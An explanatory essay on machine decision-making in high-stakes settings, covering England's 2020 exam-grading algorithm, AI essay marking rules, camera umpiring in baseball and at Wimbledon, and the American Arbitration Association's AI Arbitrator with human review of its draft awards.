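Pupils like her could not appeal themselves. FE Week's *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels* explains that only a school or college could appeal, either by claiming an administrative error or by showing that its past pupils were a poor guide to that year's, for example because a single-sex school had started to admit both sexes. A week before results day, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) added that schools could also appeal where the model might harm individual high-ability pupils. Maya's school might have won on that ground, but only if it had noticed the problem and had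 staff free in August to make the case. Cuthbert (2020), in *A-Levels 2020*, had warned before results day that dissatisfied pupils would probably have no option but to sit exams in the autumn, forcing many to take a gap year.

The government then asked Ofqual to let pupils use their mock exam results in appeals. Schools Week's *Ofqual removes mock exam appeals policy just hours after publication* reports that Ofqual published the rules on Saturday 15 August and removed them the same day. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual abandoned the model. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised for causing "real anguish" and announced that each pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

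The Office for Statistics Regulation later reviewed how all four UK nations had graded pupils that summer. Its report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that people had checked few individual results before release because the exam regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. The Office considered the outcry over large drops predictable and thought someone should have looked into such cases first. This would have been feasible in England, where reviewing every drop of two grades or more would have meant about ten cases at each of the about 2,600 schools and colleges in Ofqual's figures by type of school. But such a review would have missed Maya, who lost only one grade.

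### Judging a pupil by other people's results

The UK Parliament petition *Award A level grades predicted by schools and colleges*, one of those against the model, included the line "This grades the school, not the student." Part of this complaint is about outcomes, since a formula that starts from a school's past results tends to give too low a grade to a pupil who is much better than her predecessors, and too high a grade to a weak pupil at a school that normally does well. These errors can cancel out in the national figures even though the affected pupils still have the wrong grades, and those whose grades are too high rarely protest.

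The complaint is also about process, and that objection would hold even if the formula had given Maya exactly the grade she would have earned in the exam. People accept group statistics in some decisions. An insurer charges a careful 18-year-old driver more because other 18-year-olds crash. She may resent it, but the premium isn't meant to measure how well she drives. A grade is meant to measure what a particular pupil knows, and universities and employers read it that way, but in 2020 it partly reflected what other pupils had known in 2017.

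Statistics affect grades in an ordinary year too. Exam boards use a national prediction to help decide how many marks an A requires, though senior examiners also look at pupils' scripts. But the boundary is the same for every school, and a pupil's grade depends on whether her own script reaches it.

Ofqual replied to both forms of the objection. The day before results day, Ofqual said in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, either alone or together with the statistics. For larger classes, however, the only judgement used was the teachers' ranking of students, which shows who is best in a class but not how good that student is.

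The technical report describes a test on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their true result, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But "within one grade" is a loose standard, because a university offer can depend on a single grade. A pupil who suspects a mistake in ordinary marking can also have the script re-marked, but in 2020 there were no scripts.

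The strongest reply is that the alternative, using teachers' grades, was also unfair. Those grades were too high, and by different amounts. If one school took the instructions to mean a pupil's result on their best day and another took them to mean an average day, equally able pupils would get different grades. The reversal let that happen, and it also meant that at least 13.9% of grades were A*, so the grade distinguished less between strong candidates. The pupils who lost out because their teachers had been cautious are hard to identify, which may be why few people campaigned for them.

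Evidence of bias against poorer pupils is weaker than the protests implied. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that attainment gaps between groups did not widen, although the belief that poorer pupils had suffered was a main cause of the anger. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the difference between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils at A* and A, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. But keeping gaps from widening is a modest aim, because a model can achieve it by reproducing the gaps that already exist. A clever pupil at a school with poor past results can still get too low a grade, even if the average for her group is correct.

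Teachers' estimates and the formula's grades were both predictions of an exam nobody sat. But teachers based their estimates on the pupil's own essays and tests, so the pupil could have raised the estimate by doing better work. That seems a good reason to prefer the teachers' estimates for certifying an individual, even if the formula was the better guide to a whole school's results. If there had been time, Ofqual could have used the formula to identify schools whose predictions looked too generous, then asked those schools for evidence before changing anyone's grade.

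### How a machine learns to mark

A machine marker avoids much of this objection because it reads what the pupil wrote. It could give Maya's essay an A* even if nobody at her school had ever received one.

Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, distinguishes four kinds of system. The first three learn from answers that people have already marked. Developers train the program on a large set of these answers until its marks come close to the human ones, then test it on marked answers that were not used in training. The oldest kind measures features that its designers choose, such as vocabulary or the number of spelling mistakes, and learns how much weight to give each. Newer systems learn directly from the text which patterns go with high marks. A general-purpose language model can skip this training and follow a prompt containing the question and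 the mark scheme.

| System | Can experts trace how it reached a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Where might bias come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen features, trained on marked answers | Yes | Yes | Human marking |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | Human marking |
| Language model given extra training on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marking and the model's original training text |
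| Language model following a prompt | No | Not necessarily | The model's original training text |

Much of the research on machine marking concerns easier tasks than marking an A-level history essay. In some studies, programs mark answers of up to two or three sentences and have to recognise different ways of making the same correct point. In others, programs score essays of around 300 words, often by people learning English, for the quality of the writing rather than the content. A history examiner has to judge whether an argument of several pages is coherent and whether the evidence supports it.

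### Measuring agreement with human markers

Essays have no answer key, so researchers usually test a marking program by comparing its marks with those of human markers. The simplest measure is the percentage of essays on which they agree, but this can mislead. If human markers gave 70% of essays three marks and the rest two, a program that gave every essay three marks without reading any would agree with them 70% of the time.

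A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the program that doesn't read the essays, actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 70%, so kappa is 0. Suppose another program gives three marks to 70% of essays, as the human markers do, and agrees with them on 85% of essays. Chance would produce agreement on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1. When the mark scale is longer, researchers often use a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference.

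The natural benchmark for machine marking is how well two human markers agree. Williamson argues that meeting this benchmark does not by itself show that a machine's marks are valid. The machine may have copied the human markers' prejudices along with their skill. It may also give the right marks for the wrong reasons. If good essays tend to be long, a program that rewards length can closely match examiners' marks until pupils find out and pad their essays.

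An overall kappa can also be high even when a minority of scripts are marked poorly. Williamson cites studies in which the accuracy of AI marking varied between demographic groups. Machine marking is also weak on answers its designers did not expect, since the hardest questions for it are those with many correct answers that nobody can list in advance. A brilliant essay unlike any in the training set could get a mediocre mark, a milder version of what happened to Maya. Human examiners can miss originality too, though less uniformly than a single program.

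Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that developers need evidence for each qualification, type of question and group of candidates. The paper sets out principles and does not test the latest models, which have improved a good deal since January 2026. Better models may well mark better, but a strong result on short science answers would still be weak evidence of how well they mark history essays.

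### What England allows

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a pupil's work. Tes' *Exams* reports that this is partly because AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain, and partly because the rules require a human judgement, however good the technology. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces that requirement to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking", and adds that the ban covers marking by schools and colleges for Gateway's qualifications. The definition doesn't explain why the assessor should have to be a person.

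According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that pupils taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He also said that appeals, which now give pupils a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" if AI had marked first. The second point seems to be mainly about cost, since a person could always mark the script afresh. But the two points are connected, because a pupil who cannot find out why she got 14 out of 25 cannot tell whether an appeal is worth making.

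In July 2026, FE Week's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* reported that he considered AI "not actually as good as you might think" at marking, because it makes mistakes, invents things and reflects biases. He also called for legislation to set out what AI may and may not do. Human markers also make mistakes and have biases, so whether accuracy justifies the ban depends on whether AI or human markers do worse on a given paper.

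Ofqual encourages the use of AI to check human marking. A program could mark every script after the examiner has finished and flag large differences for a senior examiner to review. This carries less risk of automation bias than asking examiners to approve a machine's marks, because the first examiner marks each script without seeing the machine's mark. It also saves less money, since people still mark everything.

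### Comments on a draft and grades that decide a place

These problems give little reason to reject software that comments on a draft. If it tells a pupil that her second paragraph makes a claim without evidence, she can reread the paragraph to check. If the comment is wrong, she can ignore it or ask her teacher. She may also get comments the same evening, while she still remembers what she was trying to say, instead of a fortnight later. Bias still matters. In one study, an AI gave softer feedback to Black students, and a pupil who always receives gentle comments may never learn what is wrong with her work. But a teacher who reads some of the comments has a chance to notice and correct the pattern before it does much harm.

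A final grade gives a pupil much less to check. It reduces several hours of work to one letter, and by the time she can challenge it, a university may have given her place to someone else. It also compares her with strangers, so a mistakenly high grade for one candidate can harm another who will never know about it. These are reasons to require far better evidence before a machine decides grades, and to provide a human marker whom the pupil can ask for an explanation.

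It is not always clear in advance whether a mark will be used only for practice or as evidence for a grade. When teachers marked mock exams in the winter of 2019–20, they were mostly giving pupils practice, but by June those marks were evidence for A-level grades. A school that lets software mark its mocks because little depends on them should therefore keep the scripts.

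## Machine umpires in baseball and tennis

Sport is the clearest working case of machines settling low-stakes disputes, because many of its disputes concern a single fact, both sides accept the rule before play starts, and everyone wants an answer within seconds. Cameras can settle whether a tennis ball landed behind a line, whereas no answer key can settle what grade an essay deserves. Major League Baseball (MLB) and the Wimbledon tennis championships both now rely on camera systems. In MLB, an umpire makes the first call and players can appeal to the camera system, while at Wimbledon the system makes the first call and players cannot appeal.

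### How a baseball challenge works

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. If it didn't, the pitch is a "ball", and four of those send the batter to first base. Umpires get about 94% of these calls right, according to MLB's guide, *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026).

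Since the start of the 2026 season, players have been able to challenge the umpire's call. Twelve cameras in each ballpark track the ball to within about a sixth of an inch. The system compares the ball's position with a zone that is as wide as the plate (17 inches) and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. A pitch that touches any part of the zone is a strike.

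Only the pitcher, catcher or batter may challenge a call, by tapping their cap or helmet straight after the pitch, with no help from anyone else. The scoreboard then shows where the ball went, and the call stands or changes. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A team that enters an extra inning with none left gets one more. The system determines only where the ball went. If a changed call leaves it unclear where the runners should be, the umpires decide, according to a guide published by AARP, an American organisation for older people.

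MLB tried the system in 288 spring training games in 2025, and the results predicted those of the first full season well. The 2026 figures come from the Associated Press article *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

| | Spring training 2025 | Regular season 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game | 4.1 | 4.35 |
| Calls overturned | 52.2% | 54% |
| Success rate of catchers | 56% | 59% |
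| Success rate of batters | 50% | 49% |
| Success rate of pitchers | 41% | 40% |

The machine upheld the umpire in 46% of the season's 10,557 challenges, so players won 54%. *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (Blum, 2026) reports that players won 59% of challenges in the first 25 playoff games, but with only 121 challenges, that rise could easily be chance.

Challenges averaged 13.8 seconds in the 2025 trial. Three weeks into the 2026 season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported 15 to 20 seconds per challenge, or about 1 to 1.5 minutes per game. Games were averaging 2 hours 42 minutes, three to six minutes longer than in the previous three seasons, so challenges accounted for only part of the increase.

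### Who benefits from a right to challenge

Challenges leave most of the umpires' mistakes uncorrected. If batters let roughly 150 pitches go by in a typical game, an umpire who is right 94% of the time gets nine of them wrong, and successful challenges correct about 2.3 of those.

Ideally, players would challenge the mistakes that matter most, but they have about a second to decide. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026), a paper on when to use a challenge, compares two calls from the first inning of different games. Starling Marte took a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. According to public tracking data, the pitch was outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base, when much less was at stake.

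In simplified form, a player should challenge when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the umpire was wrong, G is the value of correcting the call, and C is the value of keeping the challenge for later. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a challenge is worth 0.1 runs. If correcting the call is worth 0.5 runs, the player should challenge even with only a 20% chance of being right. If it is worth 0.05 runs, the player needs to be at least 67% sure.

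A high success rate can therefore be a sign of too much caution. After three weeks, the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto had won all six of his challenges, and CBS Sports concluded that he wasn't challenging enough. According to one calculation cited by the Associated Press, the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, and Cleveland lost a net 13.4.

Those gains and losses reflect a new skill, judging when to appeal, and sports are meant to reward skill. The same design would be harder to defend in a dispute over a tenant's deposit, because a tenant who lacks that skill is just as entitled to a correct decision as one who has it.

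### Why baseball did not automate every call

Baseball tried full automation first, in the independent Atlantic League in 2019. KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system* describes early tests in which the umpire heard "ball" or "strike" through an earpiece and made the usual hand signal. The Florida State League tried a challenge system in 2022. Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues, used both systems in 2023 and 2024, and by the end of 2024 MLB had set full automation aside.

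The technology was good enough for South Korea's top league to adopt full automation. According to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026), the league has used machine calls for every pitch in every regular-season game since 2024, and its players cannot challenge them. MLB's guide describes challenges as a "middle ground" between robot umpires and human error, and cites no trial result that counted against full automation.

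Public opinion may have influenced the choice. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules with technology, reports that 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation. Most fans therefore wanted a person to make the first call (77%) and machines to have some part in the calls (70%).

Challenges also preserve more of the existing game. A skilled catcher can catch a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) observes that under the challenge format players can still influence the umpire and contest calls, and that deciding when to ask for a review becomes part of the game. These reasons concern process rather than accuracy, since full automation would correct more mistakes. Players and fans are entitled to decide what they value in their own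 sport, even if outsiders may find it odd to protect the skill of misleading an umpire.

Players had some say in the decision. Sports Illustrated reports that six owners, four players and one umpire sat on the committee that approved the system. The vote was not unanimous, but at least one player supported the change.

### Wimbledon without line judges

From 2007 to 2024, line judges at Wimbledon made the calls and players could challenge them, much as in baseball. In 2025 the tournament removed the line judges and used cameras to make every "out" and "fault" call. Sally Bolton, chief executive of the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, insisted that the new system was "not AI", according to the Associated Press article *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*. The system tracks the ball and calls the lines automatically, but people have to keep it running.

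At Wimbledon on 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from taking a 5–4 lead in the first set against Sonay Kartal, a British player, when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long. The line-calling system didn't call it out. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025) reports that the operators had mistakenly switched off the system on part of the court for a whole game, and it missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, had made the first two himself without knowing that the system was off. After the third, he stopped the match, consulted the review official and had the players replay the point. Kartal won the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

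Wimbledon had kept an umpire with the authority to rule, but had removed most of what he needed to take over from the machine. Bolton said that Helwerth could have made the call, and assumed he felt he hadn't seen the ball properly. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he thought the ball was out. An umpire who expects a machine to call the lines has less reason to watch them closely, and nobody had warned Helwerth that he needed to. Wimbledon had also scrapped the old replay procedure, as the Associated Press noted that day, so he couldn't check the call that way.

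The design also made it hard to notice that the system was off. The system announces when a ball is out and stays silent when it is in, so for three calls its silence suggested that the ball was in. For 2026 the club added "out" and "fault" signs to the scoreboards, according to the All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026). The signs help anyone who misses the spoken call, but they would also stay blank if the system were off. A light showing that the cameras were running would address the problem more directly.

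The club's main remedy was to stop operators from switching off the ball tracking by hand, which prevents the same mistake but not other failures. On 24 June 2026, a power cut disabled line calling at Wimbledon's qualifying tournament and stopped play for almost 90 minutes, according to Putney.news' *Lights out at Roehampton*. One match stopped on set point (tennis.kiwi, *Lulu Sun falls just short after bizarre stoppage at Wimbledon qualifying*, 2026). With line judges on court, play could probably have continued. Baseball is less exposed because its umpires still call every pitch, so if the cameras fail, players lose only the ability to challenge calls.

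Human rulings can prompt suspicions of bias. Pavlyuchenkova accused Helwerth of favouring Kartal "because she is local". There is no evidence that he did, but a player has much less reason to suspect a camera of home bias, which is a process reason for using one. Other process reasons favour line judges. Pavlyuchenkova thought tennis was losing some of the charm of having people on court, and Karen Khachanov said the courts now seemed too big and players felt lonely (RNZ, 2025).

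Since 2026, Wimbledon has let players on six courts request unlimited video reviews of some of the umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Players still cannot challenge an electronic line call, as Reuters (2026) reports. Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper both complained about the system's accuracy in 2025. They may have been wrong, but a right to have an official check the footage would help to settle such doubts. It would also have given Pavlyuchenkova a remedy when the system made no call.

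### Turning a rule into a measurement

Tennis was fairly easy to automate because the rule already referred to a painted line. Baseball had no such line, so before MLB could use cameras to call strikes, it had to define a strike exactly. Someone involved in the testing told AARP that this was "probably the hardest question we had to answer". MLB changed the strike zone's height limits several times during the Triple-A trials.

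Under the traditional rulebook, the strike zone is a three-dimensional space above the plate, and its top and bottom depend on the batter's stance. MLB's system uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate and ignores the stance, so a batter can't lower the top of the zone by crouching. A curving pitch that clips the front corner of the zone but is outside it by the middle of the plate is a strike under the rulebook but a ball under the system.

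South Korea's league made different choices.

| | MLB | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom and top of the zone, as a share of height | 27% and 53.5% | 27.64% and 56.35% (in 2024) |
| Width | The plate, 43.18 cm | The plate plus 2 cm on each side, 47.18 cm |
| Where the ball must be within the height limits | Above the middle of the plate | Above both the middle and the back of the plate |
| A ball that only partly overlaps the zone | Strike | Not stated in the published rules |

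For a six-foot batter, the top of the Korean strike zone in 2024 was about two inches higher than the top of MLB's current zone. That difference is twelve times the cameras' margin of error, so how a league defines the zone can matter far more than how precisely the cameras measure the pitch. The published Korean rules also don't specify whether a ball that only partly overlaps the zone counts as a strike. Because a baseball is about 7 cm across, that could make more difference at the sides than the extra 2 cm.

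Once people have chosen the definition, the machine only has to describe where the ball went, which even Robbins's rule against machine evaluation would allow. Either definition works well enough because the exact edges of the zone are partly arbitrary. It matters most that players know where the edges are and that both teams pitch to the same zone.

Some rules outside sport can also be checked by measurement. A speed limit is already a number, so a camera can check whether a driver exceeded it. But few disputes can be settled so easily. A landlord could replace "fair wear and tear" with a rule that any burn wider than 2 cm counts as damage, and software could apply that rule to a photograph. The original phrase, however, lets an adjudicator consider how old the carpet was and how long the tenant had lived there. The new rule would be easier to automate, but it would sometimes fail to divide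 the cost of damage fairly between landlord and tenant, which was the purpose of the original.

Tennis still has some rules that require judgment, such as hindrance, where the question is whether a player unfairly put off an opponent. Wimbledon leaves that call to the umpire, subject to video review, because it can't be settled by measuring against a line on the court. Most disputes that reach an arbitrator are even harder to settle by measurement, since they depend on documents and argument.

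## An AI that drafts arbitration awards in construction disputes

Arbitration is a private alternative to going to court. Two sides agree that an arbitrator will decide their dispute and that the decision, called an award, will bind them. They often agree to this in their contract, before any dispute arises. Courts usually enforce the award without checking whether the arbitrator got the facts or the law right, so the losing side has little chance of a second hearing.

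The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs arbitrations across the United States, launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The system reads both sides' documents and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had used AI to generate awards before.

Suppose a tiling firm claims $20,000 from a building contractor for extra work, and the contractor replies that the original price covered it. Who is right depends on drawings, emails and the wording of the contract's clause on changes to the job.

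### From filing to award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the tiling firm pays $2,500 to file its claim. This covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it agrees, the two sides take turns submitting their arguments and evidence. There is no hearing, and the arbitrator considers only those submissions.

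| Step | Who does it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the claims, evidence and law | AI, with corrections from the parties | Yes |
| Choice of human arbitrator | AI, from the association's list | Yes, and either side can object |
| Analysis of the key issues | AI, with feedback from the arbitrator | No |
| Draft award with brief reasons | AI | No |
| Final award | Human arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite the draft | Yes |

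The association describes the parties as the "first level of human oversight" in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Their check is useful but covers only the early steps. The tiling firm will probably notice if the summary leaves out an email in which the contractor's site manager approved the extra tiles. But the firm never sees the later analysis, so it cannot object if that analysis gives the email too little weight.

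Once the human arbitrator signs the award, neither side can appeal it. Either side has ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Parties who want more protection can agree at the start that the award will be advisory.

### Why construction came first

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). It built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm.

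The first cases had to involve only two parties and no live witnesses. When witnesses testify, how they answer questions is part of the evidence, and software trained on written awards cannot learn to assess that. In a documents-only case, the arbitrator and the software read the same files. A third party would complicate the analysis because the contractor might owe the tiling firm money but be entitled to recover it from an architect.

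Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, partners at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, write in Law360 (2025) that documents-only construction disputes are usually small, fairly standardised and based on familiar forms of contract. Ordinary arbitration can cost more than these disputes are worth. These are good reasons to start with them, though excluding witnesses doesn't remove every question of credibility. Someone still has to decide whom to believe if the site manager writes that he never approved the tiles and the tiler writes that the manager did.

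A system trained on past awards learns to decide as arbitrators have, and they may have decided wrongly. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that it may reproduce arbitrators' assumptions about liability, damages or the meaning of contracts. Because awards are often confidential, outsiders would struggle to detect these assumptions. The human reviewer may miss them too. If construction arbitrators have tended to undervalue small firms' claims for delay, a reviewer from the same profession could read a draft that does the same and see nothing wrong.

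### Projected savings and a slow start

In October 2025, before anyone could file a case, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) was advertising savings from "early testing". Its user guide, *Understanding the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), put them at 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost. In *International Arbitration* (2026), the law firm Akin Gump reports another projection that a typical small case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

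These projections do not match, since going from 60 days to 30, or from 75 to 45, saves 40–50% of the time. The shorter times also look optimistic given the deadlines in the rules. The contractor's response, the two main submissions and the tiling firm's reply can each take ten business days, or eight weeks in all. The parties then comment on the summaries, and the arbitrator has up to another week to issue the award. If both sides used all their time, the case would take more than 60 days, unless the association starts counting later. AI can shorten the analysis and drafting, but it does little to shorten the weeks the parties spend gathering their emails.

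The AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the need for both sides to consent. Consent is hard to get in a dispute over an unpaid bill. The tiling firm wants its money quickly, but the contractor keeps the $20,000 until the case ends, so it has little reason to agree to a faster process.

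The association has since widened the range of cases. In mid-July 2026, its *AI Arbitration Explained* still described the tool as limited to construction and unsuitable for cases with several parties, large sums or oral testimony. Its current page, *AI Arbitrator*, also offers the service for two-party, documents-only commercial disputes. The page gives the same 20–25% time saving as in October 2025 but no count of completed cases, so the figure is still best read as a projection.

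The move into commercial disputes will test how much the system depends on its training data. Bates and Torres-Fowler put the training set at about 1,400 documents-only cases and thought similar collections would be hard to find in other fields. Commercial disputes are also more varied, ranging from late steel deliveries to the terms of software licences. A newer language model may need fewer examples, but the association would have to show that its drafts were as reliable in commercial cases as in construction cases.

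### Whether a signature keeps the decision human

The association insists that every award is "the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's". Yet under the rules, anyone who uses the process consents to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The two statements are consistent if the preliminary decision has no force until the arbitrator adopts it. The arbitrator then has formal authority, but how much real authority they have depends on how the review works.

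The arbitrator learns about the dispute through the software's summaries, list of key issues and analysis of those issues. The obvious danger is automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily. Gorer notes that behavioural research has found this bias among people who review machine recommendations, and worries that arbitrators will end up approving the software's reasoning instead of doing their own. But Gorer gives no figures for the size of the effect among arbitrators, which is what matters here.

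Eedi's tutors changed about a quarter of the messages an AI drafted for pupils, which is encouraging. But those messages were short, and the tutors had the pupil's mistake in front of them. To check properly whether a draft award represents the tiling dispute accurately, an arbitrator must read the contract, the drawings and the emails, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

The fee also limits how much the arbitrator is likely to read. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1,500 of the $2,500 goes to an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour. That pays for less than four hours. This may be plenty for a simple unpaid invoice, but it isn't for a 300-page file.

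Review can also introduce errors. The number left at the end is:

errors left = wrong drafts − wrong drafts corrected + right drafts spoiled

Suppose that 8 of every 100 drafts reach the wrong outcome, and that a reviewer corrects 4 of them but changes 1 correct outcome to a wrong one. That leaves 5 errors, which equals the invented 5% error rate of the human adjudicator in the expected-cost test, so on these figures the parties would lose no accuracy by choosing the cheaper process. They would lose accuracy with a reviewer who corrected fewer errors or introduced more.

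| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Outcomes left unchanged | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Fairly careful | 4 | 1 | 95 | 5 |
| Too trusting | 1 | 0 | 99 | 7 |
| Too confident | 4 | 5 | 91 | 9 |
| Perfect | 8 | 0 | 92 | 0 |

The association could not tell good reviewers from bad ones by how often they changed the outcome. The overconfident reviewer has the approval rate closest to the perfect reviewer's but leaves the most errors, even more than if nobody had checked.

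If the AI's drafts were better, reviewing them would do less to improve accuracy. Suppose only 2 drafts in 100 were wrong, and the fairly careful reviewer still caught half the errors and spoiled about 1% of the good drafts. The reviewer would correct one draft and spoil another, leaving two errors, as many as without a review. After approving fifty sound drafts, a reviewer might also find it hard to read the next one critically. Human sign-off could still be worth having because it gives the parties someone responsible for the award, but that benefit concerns the process rather than accuracy, and the parties might reasonably ask how much they are paying for it.

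The platform requires arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues before they set the amounts to be paid. In its *Release Notes* of July 2026, the association reported fixing a fault that had let them skip this step, and another that sometimes made an AI assistant give the same answer about different documents. It had not yet fixed a fault that could make a page of case highlights wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement. Such faults are normal in new software, and an arbitrator who opened the original documents would catch most of them, but one who relied on the summaries might decide the case without reading the claimant's argument.

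A better safeguard would be for arbitrators to write down a provisional outcome before they see the AI's analysis. Doing this in every case would use up much of the saving, but doing it in one case in ten would show how often the AI and an independent arbitrator disagreed. The association could also give arbitrators practice drafts with known errors and count how many they find.

Experience may make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. A survey by the association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, announced in *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it considerably more than those who don't. Regular users may have learned that the tools are reliable, but people who already trusted AI may also have been the first to use it, and frequent use may make people less careful.

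The best defence of the process is that judges have long signed opinions drafted by their law clerks, and few people conclude that the clerks decided the cases. But a judge chooses the clerk, works with them for months and learns which parts of their work need checking. With the AI Arbitrator, the software selects the human arbitrator, and one who handles only a few of these cases a year may never learn where its drafts tend to go wrong.

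### Consent between businesses and consent in standard terms

In *AI in Arbitration*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), the senior judge for civil cases in England and Wales, sees no great cause for concern if parties agree to let a machine make the final decision. Companies already choose which country's law will govern their contract and who will settle their disputes, and he argues that they may equally choose a machine. He distinguishes this from imposing a machine's decision on people in public courts.

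That argument is persuasive for the contractor and the tiling firm, provided both understand the process and could have had ordinary arbitration instead. If a party has a claim to a human decision, it can trade that claim for a quicker or cheaper decision. Consent doesn't make the award more accurate, but the two firms bear the cost of any mistake and can weigh it against what they save. The tiling firm may feel it has little choice, because ordinary arbitration would cost too much to be worth bringing. Even so, the AI Arbitrator gives the firm an option it didn't have before, and the contractor didn't create the pressure to accept it.

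Consent means much less when one side writes the contract. Suppose a homeowner signs a builder's standard terms, which send every dispute to AI-led arbitration. She probably hasn't read that clause, couldn't have changed it, and has no idea how such a system handles complaints about leaking roofs, though the builder may know very well. The association's Resolution Simulator lets one party submit its side of a dispute and receive a simulated decision based on the same kind of analysis. A homeowner would benefit from using it to find out whether her claim is worth pursuing, but a builder with fifty disputes a year could learn which arguments succeed and adjust both its submissions and its contracts.

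This problem could arise even in construction, because some customers are homeowners. The association's July update began to record homeowner information about both sides for "reporting and compliance needs". According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association expects the tool to extend to consumer and employment disputes eventually. Lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

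The present rules offer some protection, because a respondent can refuse the AI process after a dispute has begun and still have an ordinary arbitration if the contract requires one. However, Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree to the AI Arbitrator in advance, and Bates and Torres-Fowler expect contracts to start including such clauses. For consumers and employees, an agreement should count only if they make it after a dispute has begun and they know what is at stake. They should also be able to choose a human arbitrator without paying much more, since a much higher price would leave them with no real choice.

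Vos points out that some 60 million people a year are content for eBay to settle their disputes within 24 hours, and he very much doubts that humans decide them. But eBay's users accept its terms when they join, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would choose if offered a person. Many would surely still take the quick answer in a dispute about a pair of shoes, but a homeowner with a $20,000 claim about her roof might want a person to decide it.

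Gorer also worries that small claims will go to AI while large ones still get long human deliberation. If so, people with little money will consent to machines more often than people with a lot. They may still be better off than if they had no affordable way to bring a claim, but their consent would be little evidence that they prefer a machine.

### Whether courts will enforce the awards

An award is worth little to the tiling firm if the contractor refuses to pay and a court won't enforce the award. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 allows courts to cancel an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a citation invented by AI would be enough on its own for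 a court to cancel an award.

An award that a human has reviewed and signed therefore seems fairly safe under American law, but one with no human signature would be more doubtful. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, questions whether the Act covers an award made entirely by a machine, even though the Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. So a human signature may protect an award in court even when the human's review did not make the award more accurate.

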